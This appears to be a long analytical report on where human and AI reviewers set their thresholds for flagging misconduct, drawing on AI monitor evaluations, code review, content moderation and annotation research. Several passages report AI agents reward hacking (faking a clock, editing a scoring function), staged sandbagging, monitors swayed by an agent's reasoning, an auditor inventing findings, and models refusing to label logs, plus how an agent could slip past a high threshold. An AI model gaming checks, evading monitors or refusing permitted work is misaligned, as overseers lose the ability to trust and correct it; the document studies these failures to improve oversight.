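In Zhou's experiment, students relied more on an alarm when it was more reliable. Those whose alarm was right 70% of the time said they felt they had to check every "safe" image carefully, and they found it unacceptable when another version hid those images. Students with a 90% alarm were happy to let it sort the safe images. The students also improved less on the alarm's own performance as it became more reliable. With a simple danger-or-safe alarm, their sensitivity (d′) was about 70% higher than the alarm's at 70% reliability but only 11% higher at 90%. With a four-level alarm, which added "warning" and "possible safe", students at 90% reliability had a lower d′ (1.87) than the alarm alone (2.56). Each reliability level had only six students, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

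Reviewing AI agents resembles the version that hid the safe images. The company, rather than the reviewer, has decided to treat unflagged records as safe, so a reviewer who stops trusting the monitor can't compensate by checking more of those records.

A company can check those records by having people read a random sample, but this is hard to do well. With the 5% monitor, a sample of 1,000 unflagged records would contain one or two bad ones on average. The reviewer in the example, using the best cutoff of 3.1, would recognize only about 13% of them. The sample is useful mainly if reviewers investigate each record much more thoroughly than they would a flagged one.

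### How often AI monitors are right

Researchers need transcripts with trustworthy labels to test monitors, and METR built MALT because no public collection of them existed. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. Contractors and METR's staff read 2,690 of them, judged 1,014 to be benign and confirmed some behavior of interest in the other 1,676. METR presumes that the remaining 8,229 are benign but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If those errors are all missed misbehavior, a perfect monitor would seem to have a 6% false alarm rate on these transcripts, so METR evaluated monitors only on the reviewed ones.

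METR set the false alarm rate at 5% because its researchers estimated that this was about as many wrong flags as they could handle during an evaluation. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (METR, 2026) uses the same rate. Choosing a threshold this way is practical, but the choice depends on how much time people have and not on how much harm a miss would do. It also doesn't scale, because at Anthropic's volume a 5% rate would produce millions of wrong flags a week.

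At this rate, METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Some of the misses were surprisingly obvious. One agent, assigned to make a program run faster, instead altered the clock so that the scoring script measured a second as a thousandth of a second. A monitor running on OpenAI's o4-mini gave this transcript a suspicion score of 0 and praised the agent's optimizations as valid. Monitors also rarely gave intermediate scores. This limits how finely a company can adjust the threshold, because moving it from 3 to 6 changes little if nearly every score is 0 or 10.

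In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's test in October. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested, and added the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every model caught, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass.

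The sandbagging results are weaker evidence about real misconduct. METR found no natural examples of the most severe kinds, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the reasoning. METR warns that these staged cases are often obvious. A capable model that was really sandbagging might look like a weaker model, and no single transcript would reveal it. Most of the reward hacking is real, but only 103 examples were unprompted, so estimates of detection are imprecise.

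MALT also can't show how common misbehavior is, because METR searched for suspicious runs, partly by looking for words such as "cheating" and "exploit". A company has to supply its own base rate, which strongly affects precision. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a detection rate of about 98% for reward hacking in Hall and Thompson's test. With that detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, 100,000 records would give these results.

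| | 1% of records are bad | 0.1% of records are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad records flagged | 980 | 98 |
| Innocent records flagged | 4,950 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 17% | 1.9% |

Better detection would hardly raise precision. With 80% detection for sandbagging, precision is 14% when 1% of records are bad and 1.6% when 0.1% are, not much lower than for reward hacking. Reducing false alarms would help more. For half of all flags to be right when 0.1% of records are bad, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

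According to OpenTools, Hall and Thompson themselves project 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That is a precision of 40%, higher than in either column of the table. At the table's detection and false alarm rates, about 3% of records would have to be bad to reach that precision.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehavior, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The first conclusion depends on how harmful a miss is and whether people have time to read the flags, since a precision of 2% can be acceptable. The second holds only when misbehavior is fairly common. To estimate a base rate, an auditor subtracts the expected false alarms from the flags. If 0.1% of records are bad, the monitor flags 5.09% of all records, nearly all of them by mistake. An auditor who believed the false alarm rate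 was 4.9% instead of 5% would estimate the base rate at 0.2%, twice its real value.

A person and a monitor together may do much better than the monitor alone. Anthropic reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that were overtly sabotaging their work and flagged neither of two benign models. But two benign models are too few to measure a false alarm rate, because a process that wrongly flags half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

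How a developer trains a monitor also affects its false alarm rate. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an AI auditor for investigations that looked concerning, or for correctly finding a planted behavior. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, but they still had to include models with no planted behavior to keep false positives low. The best version used such models for half of its training.

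### OpenAI's case for precision over recall

Some developers prefer a monitor that misses more and interrupts people less. OpenAI made this choice for an AI code reviewer, which reads proposed changes to a program and comments on likely bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want the reviewer to make the comments that maximize

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verify − P(incorrect) × C_FA

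C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C_verify is the cost of checking the comment, and C_FA is the damage from a false alarm. A comment is worth making when this amount is above zero, which means that

P(correct) > (C_verify + C_FA) / (C_saved + C_FA)

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes, a wrong comment wastes another 10, and a correct one saves an hour. The reviewer should then comment only when the comment is at least 21% likely to be right. If a correct comment saves less time than it takes to check, as in Trębacz and colleagues' example of a typo in a personal research notebook, the threshold is above 100% and no comment is worthwhile.

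They go further than the formula and deliberately accept lower recall, because they think people will bypass a slow or noisy tool. Accepting lower recall can prevent more bugs overall. In a hypothetical example, a noisy reviewer finds 90% of bugs, but half of the engineers ignore it, so it prevents 45%. A quieter reviewer that finds only 60% prevents 54% if nine in ten engineers pay attention to it.

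Engineers at OpenAI do seem to pay attention to the AI reviewer, since the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases where it leaves a comment. This rate only approximates precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment if the bug is minor, or accept a wrong one because another AI tool makes the change in seconds. The rate also doesn't measure what the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues have seen fewer code changes that later needed a bug fix, which is more relevant to misses, but they give no figure.

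OpenAI wants the automated checks it uses to train models, unlike its deployed reviewer, to catch as many mistakes as possible. Trębacz and colleagues accept that these checks may be over-sensitive. No engineer has to read each verdict, so a false alarm does less harm. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas the deployed reviewer often has to guess what a developer intended. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy an over-sensitive check may become overly cautious.

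The case for precision is convincing for ordinary bugs but weaker for rare, severe misconduct. If a correct comment would prevent a break-in that takes 10,000 minutes to repair, the threshold in the example falls from 21% to 0.15%. Under the formula, suspicions at that level are worth raising, but a reviewer that comments only when it has a good chance of being right would leave out most of them.

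Ordinary bugs tend to come to light when tests fail or users complain, and engineers learn from this how much they can trust the reviewer. If an agent deliberately hides a weakness in the code, months may pass before anyone complains. The engineer will also see so few real cases that each warning looks like a waste of time, however valuable the warnings are to the company. And an agent trying to avoid detection could exploit a high threshold by making its changes look only slightly odd.

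One option is for the automated reviewer to show engineers only a few flags and send weak suspicions of severe misconduct to a security team. The engineers would then have no reason to turn the tool off. However, very few of the flags sent to the security team would be correct, so that team, rather than the engineers, could start to ignore them (the cry-wolf effect).

People who trust an AI reviewer that rarely comments may treat the absence of comments as a guarantee that the code is sound. Trębacz and colleagues call this over-reliance a serious risk and describe the reviewer as one of several layers of defense. They also watch for signs that it is too lenient on code from its own underlying model. Code authors made changes after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by AI, compared with 53% for code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly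 effective on both, but the difference could have several causes.

### When the agent explains itself

A flagged record often includes the agent's own account of its work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a long, confident account makes AI overseers less careful, and mostly found the opposite. Five language models each checked 19 restaurant recommendations, such as one for a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed exactly one. When it failed one, the models could always see customer reviews that revealed the failure.

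Chen and colleagues varied only the explanation of how an assistant had reached its recommendation. Every overseer judged each recommendation with no explanation, with a short one, with a detailed one that went through every requirement, and with a more elaborate one that also claimed the assistant had rechecked a particular requirement. In the flawed recommendations, this was the requirement the restaurant failed. The researchers analyzed 4,551 judgments.

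The overseers caught at least 99% of the flawed recommendations whatever the account looked like, but some rejected many more correct recommendations as the accounts grew more detailed.

| Overseer | Correct recommendations rejected, no account | With the most elaborate account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |

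In the last row, the order of the two Claude models is uncertain, but both changed much less than the others.

These figures come from a version in which the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they were about. Overseers cited the missing name in about 60% of their wrong rejections in that version. When the researchers added the names, Qwen's false alarm rate with the most elaborate account fell from 96% to 65%. The rate still rose with the level of detail, from 25% with no account to that 65%. Some overseers apparently rejected the recommendation if they couldn't confirm every claim in the account.

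Chen and colleagues interpret this as a change in threshold, with discrimination about the same. The change in threshold is well supported. The claim about discrimination is less certain, because the overseers caught every error at the higher levels of detail, so the estimate of d′ depends heavily on the statistical correction for perfect scores. Using harder errors would test this claim better.

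Whether a detailed account is worth including also depends on how many recommendations are flawed. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half are flawed, the account is worth including only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% are flawed, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad, assuming the same error rates.

Chen and colleagues did not test human overseers, so these results don't show how people would react. A tired reviewer may skip a long account that a language model would try to check line by line. Studies have often found that explanations make people trust an AI too much. The experiment also provides little information about cases where an agent has hidden evidence, because the overseers could always see the review that exposed the error.

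Other evidence shows that an agent's explanation can make AI monitors more lenient. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) cites an Anthropic incident report about a monitor that accepted Claude's reasoning that its environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it saw the reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. Similarly, Hall and Thompson recount that when METR used AI to read some 1,300 transcripts from a hack by AI agents, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

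The two kinds of result may be compatible. In the restaurant task, the overseer could check each claim against a customer review. In the Anthropic case, the reasoning contained an innocent explanation for actions that would otherwise look bad, and the monitor may have had little else to check that explanation against.

Hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. When METR hid it from monitors, detection of reward hacking hardly changed but detection of sandbagging got worse, because the reasoning was sometimes the only evidence of it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research into the same weakness, that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. A human reviewer could look at the actions first, write down a provisional judgment, and only then read the agent's explanation. The reviewer would still get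 the information in the reasoning, but would have an earlier judgment to compare it with.

### Interfaces that change the threshold

How a screen presents a monitor's verdict can also affect people's thresholds. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group saw no AI output. The other groups used an AI that was right 70% of the time, and saw either a yes-or-no recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives, or tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation.

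Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but their thresholds for saying that a theme was present did. People who worked alone were reluctant to say so, with a threshold 1.16 standard deviations above neutral. A recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Both of these groups also lowered their thresholds further between the training and test phases. The tools without a recommendation made no significant difference to the threshold.

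Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, since a company that measured only accuracy wouldn't notice it. A lower threshold isn't necessarily a mistake, however. People who worked alone were so reluctant to say "yes" that lowering it may have been an improvement, and anyone who gets useful advice should need less evidence to say "yes" when the advice is "yes" and more when it is "no". The more worrying result is that recommendations changed people's willingness to say "yes" without significantly improving their ability to tell when "yes" was correct.

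Knowing more about such puzzles improved discrimination but had no detectable effect on the threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, not professionals doing their own jobs. Saying yes also didn't accuse anyone. In the lie-detection experiment it did, and an algorithm's advice made people more willing to accuse there too.

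For a company that reviews AI agents, the safest design may be to show the relevant parts of the transcript before the monitor's verdict and explanation. This would take longer. Benk and Miller's participants spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, and 28.9 seconds when they got only a recommendation. A reviewer who reads a handful of serious cases a day has time for this, but a user who approves hundreds of commands probably doesn't.

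## Evidence from content moderation and data annotation

AI companies publish almost nothing about how strict their human reviewers are, so outsiders can't see what happens when a company changes its standard. Social media companies publish more. Like AI companies' reviewers, their moderators look for rare violations in a huge amount of mostly innocent material, often starting from an automated flag. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would require stronger evidence before removing a post, and it has since published figures relevant to both wrongful removals and missed violations.

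### How Meta raised its threshold

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the change in a video. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Meta's filters had scanned for every kind of violation, but would now look only for illegal and high-severity ones. Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. It would also require "much higher confidence" before its filters took anything down. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Meta planned to have several reviewers decide on removals more often.

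Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) lists the changes the company then made in the United States. It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes. For others, it added signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases added layers of review. Only some of these changes moved a threshold. Turning a filter off is like setting its threshold infinitely high, but extra signals improve discrimination between violating and acceptable content, which can reduce both kinds of error at once.

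Extra layers of review can reduce wrongful removals or catch more violations, depending on whether reviewers must agree before a post is removed. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of violating posts and wrongly flag 10% of innocent ones, and their mistakes are independent. If Meta removes a post only when both flag it, it catches 64% of violations and wrongly removes 1% of innocent posts. If one flag were enough, it would catch 96% of violations and wrongly remove 19% of innocent posts.

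The table combines Meta's reports since the change. The last column gives prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of views that go to violating content.

| Period | Wrong removals | Precision | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | One or two in ten removals | 80–90% | 0.06–0.07% |
| Early 2025 | Halved in the US | – | About 0.09% |
| Mid-2025 | Down more than 75% in the US | – | Higher |
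| Third quarter of 2025 | 36.5 million on Facebook, 16.2 million on Instagram | Over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief doubling | – | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | – | About 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Meta's mistakes clearly fell, but probably more because it removed less content than because it judged better. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a 75% reduction in mistakes, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first global precision figures. If mistakes fell from 15% to 10% of removals, that improvement alone would have cut their number by a third. For mistakes to fall by 75%, removals would also have had to fall by more than 60%. This calculation is rough because the 75% figure covers the United States, while the precision figures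 are global. But Meta did report acting on less content in a range of policy areas, and Social Media Today noted that Meta's proactive detection of bullying had dropped by 20% in three quarters.

Even after the improvement, Meta made about 570,000 wrong removals a day on the two platforms together in the third quarter of 2025, based on the company's counts reported in Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

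The global precision figure is also a poor guide to precision for any one kind of violation. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 10 million violent posts with 60% precision, overall precision would still be 91%. When Meta counts wrong removals, it avoids this problem by measuring precision separately for each kind of violation before adding up the mistakes.

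The improvement was interrupted in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that false positives more than doubled during "a very brief period" of the fourth quarter, but doesn't give the period's length or the number of posts. The cause was a bug, not a decision to lower the threshold. Complaints have continued since then. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes people who lost their accounts by mistake and often could appeal only to more AI. According to *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor* (Dobler, 2026), Meta employees have also reported wrong deletions by the AI systems. These reports don't show how common the mistakes are, and Meta's precision figure may not either, because it counts pieces of content and not accounts.

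### Did more harmful content stay up?

A higher threshold for acting on posts should leave more violating posts up, and precision can't reveal these misses because it is measured only on posts that Meta has acted on. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how reviewers label a sample of those posts, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties. Prevalence does cover posts that stayed up, and Meta reports that it hardly changed in most areas.

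Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the main exception. Its reported prevalence has roughly tripled since late 2024, and Meta has explained almost every change differently. It attributed the rise in early 2025 partly to more people sharing such content and partly to its work on reducing mistakes. It blamed the next rise on the changes it had made to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken steps to counter the rise. It attributed the third-quarter change largely to new training for the reviewers who label the samples, and the fourth-quarter fall to adjustments to detection technology. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to "real world events".

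Meta's mid-2025 explanation is the best evidence in its own reports that a higher threshold let more harmful content through, because the company had no reason to invent it. It is unclear how much of the total rise this explains. If retraining reviewers can change the reported prevalence, then part of the change comes from the measurement itself. In March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence, which makes the newest figures even harder to compare with those from 2024.

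SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, points out that Meta also relaxed its definitions of some violations while reducing enforcement. A hateful post that broke the rules in 2024 may now be allowed, so leaving it up wouldn't count as a miss or raise prevalence. SMEX also argues that Meta makes fewer mistakes partly because it looks for fewer violations. Both points are sound. They show that the figures can't rule out a large increase in harmful content, but they don't show that one happened.

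Outside researchers have tried to measure the increase directly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that violent threats rose from about 1,800 to 7,600 and hateful comments from about 6,900 to 30,000. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Anti-Defamation League found a similar rise in antisemitic comments on the pages of Jewish members of Congress, from 6.5 a day to nearly 30.

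CCDH used language models to classify the comments. Manual checks put their accuracy at about 79%, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. That figure probably describes only the comments the models flagged, because a classifier that got 21% of all comments wrong would have found far more than 9,400 threats in eight million. If a fifth of the flagged comments were wrong both before and after Meta reduced moderation, the threats still quadrupled. A harder problem is that American politics also changed in January 2025. People may have written more threats, and a comparison of two periods can't separate that from the effect of weaker moderation.

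*Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) includes Meta's response that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025. Meta's claim and CCDH's findings could both be right, because Meta's number covers views across the whole platform under its new rules, while CCDH counted comments about 100 unusually visible people by its own standard.

*Letter to Meta* (Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich, 2025) also reports individual misses. The three US senators write that their staff found blatantly antisemitic posts that users had reported and that Meta had twice reviewed and found to break no rule. More cautious filters can't explain these misses, since the posts did reach review. The Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions, has corrected both misses and wrongful removals. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech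 and Address Harms* (April 2025), it ordered the removal of three posts that advocated violence during the 2024 riots in Britain, and discussed a drag artist's video that Meta had wrongly removed over a reclaimed slur. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), it overturned a decision to leave up a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees.

The Board criticized how Meta made the January changes more than the idea of a higher threshold. It said Meta had announced them "hastily" and had not said publicly whether it first studied their effects on human rights. It asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection would do more harm in countries with armed conflicts or other crises. A missed call for violence does more damage during a riot than in a quiet week, which changes the cost ratio, so a single worldwide threshold will be too high in some places.

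An AI company that raised its threshold for accusing a model could avoid some of this confusion by first having reviewers judge a sample of records under both the old and the new rules. The difference between the two sets of judgments would show how much of any later change in the figures comes from the rules alone. The company would also have to work harder than Meta to find its false alarms, because an AI agent can't appeal a judgment the way a user can appeal the removal of a post.

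### Laws that punish leaving content up

Meta chose a higher threshold, but some laws give platforms a reason to choose a lower one. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in 2018, required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within a week. A company that systematically failed to comply risked a fine of up to 50 million euros, but the act set no fine for removing legal posts. Critics predicted that platforms would delete nearly everything people complained about.

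The platforms' first reports didn't support this. In the first half of 2018, Twitter removed about 11% of the items reported under the law, Facebook about 21% and YouTube about 27%. Echikson and Knodt (2018) concluded in *Germany's NetzDG* that the law had not led to mass takedown requests or pushed platforms to remove content before reviewing it.

Most of the complaints may have been unfounded, so a low removal rate does not prove good judgment. Facebook's numbers were also incomplete because they covered only complaints made through a special form that was hard to find. In 2019, German authorities fined the company two million euros for underreporting. How easily people can complain still matters under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has largely replaced NetzDG. In November 2026, Meta settled a case under the Act by agreeing to let EU users report illegal content in two clicks, according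 to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Other evidence is more favorable to the critics. The think tank The Future of Free Speech (2024) collected comments that had disappeared from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, and had legal experts assess them. Between 88% and nearly 100% were legal, depending on the sample. But platforms delete comments that break their own rules, and page owners can delete any they dislike, so this doesn't show that the law caused the deletions.

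Copyright law gives websites a stronger reason to remove too much. Under a 1998 US law, a website that hosts users' uploads avoids liability for copyright infringement if it promptly removes material after receiving a proper notice. If it ignores the notice and the material does infringe, a court can award up to $150,000 per work. The law generally protects a website that removes legal material in good faith.

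The formula for investigating before deciding explains why hosts might not look at the material at all. Suppose a wrong removal costs a host $1 in goodwill, and leaving up an infringing file costs it $10 on average. The host should remove anything that is more than about 9% likely to infringe. If having an employee check a file costs $5, checking is never worthwhile, because the host can remove the file unchecked and lose at most $1.

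In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. In about 4% of the requests, the targeted material plainly didn't match the work it supposedly copied. Another 28% or so were questionable, for example because the use might have been legal. These figures don't measure how often hosts acted on the requests.

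In a Dutch experiment in 2004, Sjoera Nas of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted a text by Multatuli, a writer who died in 1887, with ten internet providers, then complained to them on behalf of an invented copyright society. Seven of the ten removed the text, under European liability rules that resembled the American ones. The sample was small, but the removals were certainly wrong, because the text's copyright had expired long before.

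The difference between the two kinds of law fits the cost-ratio rule fairly well. A copyright holder can sue over a single file, so each miss adds legal risk. NetzDG punished systematic failure, so one more miss added almost nothing to the expected fine. A regulator or employer that wants people overseeing AI to be less reluctant to accuse should expect a penalty for each missed case to lower their threshold much more than a penalty for a bad overall record. The per-case penalty may also lower the threshold too far if false accusations go unpunished.

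### Inferring a labeler's cost ratio

Organizations rarely write down the cost ratio they have in mind, but their decisions may reveal it. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for inferring the threshold and cost ratio of the people who label posts as bullying or harassment. Researchers at Facebook developed the method to check whether labelers treat posts from different groups alike.

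False accusations and misses often hurt different people. If a spam filter removes a legitimate post, mainly the post's author suffers, while spam it misses bothers the people who see it. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) saw this when they tested an AI model that reported toxic comments to the volunteer moderators of a Reddit forum. The moderators asked them to shut it down because of its false alarms, each of which took up a volunteer's time. Lai and colleagues then had 240 online workers write keyword rules for when to trust such a model, and the rules made it more precise than it was on its own.

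Bakalar and colleagues think a company should choose its cost ratio openly and then check whether labelers apply it. They have experts label some of the same posts and use the experts' labels to calculate a labeler's false alarm and miss rates. With Φ⁻¹ as the function that turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, the labeler's cutoff t and discrimination are

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − false alarm rate)

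d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(miss rate)

The cutoff implies a cost ratio because it is the best one only for a labeler with particular costs. If p is the share of posts that break the rules, the implied ratio of false-alarm cost to miss cost is

[p / (1 − p)] × exp(d′t − d′²/2)

Bakalar and colleagues use the inverse, with the cost of a miss on top.

Suppose a labeler judges 1,000 posts, 100 of which break the rules. The labeler misses 30 of these and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, so the miss rate is 30% and the false alarm rate is 5%. Then t is 1.64, d′ is 2.17, and the exponential term is about 3.4. Multiplying that term by 100/900 gives a cost ratio of 0.37, so the labeler acts as if a miss were 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm and flags any post that is at least 27% likely to break the rules.

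The same error rates imply something quite different when violations are more or less common.

| Share of posts that break the rules | Implied probability needed to flag | Implied cost ratio (false alarm to miss) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1:29 |
| 10% | 27% | 1:2.7 |
| 30% | 59% | 1.4:1 |
| 50% | 77% | 3.4:1 |

This is why Bakalar and colleagues object to judging fairness by error rates. If a labeler has equal error rates for two groups, one with 10% violations and one with 30%, the labeler demands about twice as much certainty before flagging a post from the second group. Error rates also depend on easy cases. If the labeler above judged 900 more posts that said "Happy birthday!" and passed them all, the false alarm rate would halve to 2.5%, but the implied probability would only fall from 27% to 25%. If a company aimed for equal miss rates, bad actors in one group could exploit this by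 posting lots of blatant harassment. The labelers would catch all of it, the group's miss rate would fall, and the company would have to become more lenient toward the group's other posts.

Bakalar and colleagues note that the method gives wrong answers if posts fall into three clusters, such as obviously innocent, obviously violating and ambiguous, because the model allows for only two bell curves. A low d′ is also hard to interpret, because the posts may be difficult or the labeler may care so little about some group that they rush through its posts and make both kinds of mistake.

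The method also assumes that labelers choose the best cutoff for their own costs, but the experiments on rarity found that people usually adjust too little for how rare violations are. A labeler with a d′ of 2.17 who thinks both errors are equally bad and ignores rarity would put the cutoff at the midpoint. If 1% of posts break the rules, the formula then returns a cost ratio of 1:99, and a company could wrongly conclude that the labeler considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false accusation. It would be safer to compare labelers who judged the same mix of posts, because the mix then affects all of them alike.

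AI companies could apply the method to people who review flagged transcripts, but would need many seeded cases, both innocent and guilty. With only 20 innocent transcripts, for example, a reviewer who makes no false alarms has an estimated cutoff of infinity.

### What moves annotators' thresholds

A company that finds a labeler too strict or too lenient may want to correct them. Bakalar and colleagues suggest incentives and write that psychologists have shown that incentives change labelers' thresholds, but the study they cite is about recognition memory, not moderation. Evidence from annotators, the people who label data to train and test AI, is patchier than evidence from the laboratory, though several parts of their work seem to matter.

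Instructions can change people's threshold for reporting a violation even when they don't mention strictness. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (Balagopalan et al., 2023), one group said whether images and texts had certain features, such as a dog that looked aggressive. Another group saw a rule against those features and said whether each item broke it. The first group's answers implied more violations than the second group reported. The gap ranged from about 8 percentage points for pictures of clothing to about 20 for pictures of dogs.

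This is likely because people who know the rule also consider whether a violation is serious enough to matter. Reviewers of AI agents might do the same. They may answer yes more often to "Did the report leave out the deleted test?" than to "Did the agent violate the honesty policy?" If so, a company that treats answers to the first question as answers to the second will accuse agents of violations more often than its reviewers would.

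In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was probably written in African American English. This could reflect a better ability to tell offensive tweets from harmless ones as much as a higher threshold for calling a tweet offensive, because the information helps people recognize words that are harmless in that dialect.

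How much workers are paid seems to matter less than what they are paid for. Mason and Watts (2009) found in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* that higher pay made online workers do more tasks but not better ones. Many companies pay for each acceptable label and reject the rest, and a worker whose label is rejected can lose both the payment and future jobs. If any wrong answer leads to rejection, a miss and a false alarm are equally bad for the worker, even if one is worse for the company.

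Suppose 5% of items are violations, a worker has a d′ of 2, and a miss costs the company ten times as much as a false alarm. The best cutoff for the company would catch 75% of violations and wrongly flag 9% of innocent items. The best cutoff for avoiding rejection would catch only 32% and wrongly flag fewer than 1%. With the second cutoff, the worker would have fewer rejections and look more accurate, but the company would lose more. This calculation assumes that workers respond fully to the incentive, while the dot-counting experiments suggest that they would respond only partially.

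The mix of items also affects judgments. *How one block of trials influences the next*, the skin lesion study mentioned earlier, tested this on 803 users of an app for labeling medical images. They judged blocks of 80 images, each showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. Melanomas made up 50% of some blocks and 20% of others, and in some blocks the users learned after each image whether they had been right. With this feedback, users were more willing to report a melanoma after a block with many of them and more reluctant after a block with few. Blocks without feedback had no significant effect on the next one. Medical students were better at the task, but expertise made no significant difference to these effects.

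Quality-control questions provide this kind of feedback. Many companies mix items with known answers into the work and correct or dismiss people who get them wrong. In *Ensuring Quality in Crowdsourced Search Relevance Evaluation* (2010), Le and colleagues varied the mix of correct answers to these questions in a task where workers rated search results. Labels were most accurate when the questions were spread evenly over the possible answers. If nearly all the questions have the same answer, workers apparently learn to prefer it.

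If companies include misbehavior in half of the cases they seed for reviewers of AI agents, the reviewers may be less likely to favor one verdict. But misbehavior is much rarer in real cases, and reviewers who come to expect it half the time will accuse too often. That may be acceptable when reviewers are only flagging cases. When they are making accusations, the company could tell them how common misbehavior is among real cases and explain that the rate is different in the seeded ones.

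### When the answer key has its own threshold

All these measurements compare a labeler with an answer key, and someone had to decide how strict the key should be. Suppose a labeler flags 100 of 1,000 posts. A lenient panel of experts finds 60 violations, all among those 100, so the labeler has made 40 false alarms and no misses. A stricter panel finds 120 violations, including all 100, so the labeler has made no false alarms and 20 misses. For the same flags, a company using the lenient panel's key would tell the labeler to flag less, and a company using the stricter panel's key would tell them to flag more.

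The inferred cost ratio has the same weakness, because it measures how strict a labeler is relative to the experts. If the experts share the labelers' reluctance to call something harassment, the method won't detect it.

Models trained on human labels also learn the annotators' threshold for applying them. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a screen for labeling hate speech and offensive language. The share of tweets that annotators labeled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and so did the predictions of models trained on those labels. Balagopalan and colleagues likewise found that models trained on judgments of features were harsher than those trained on judgments of rule violations.

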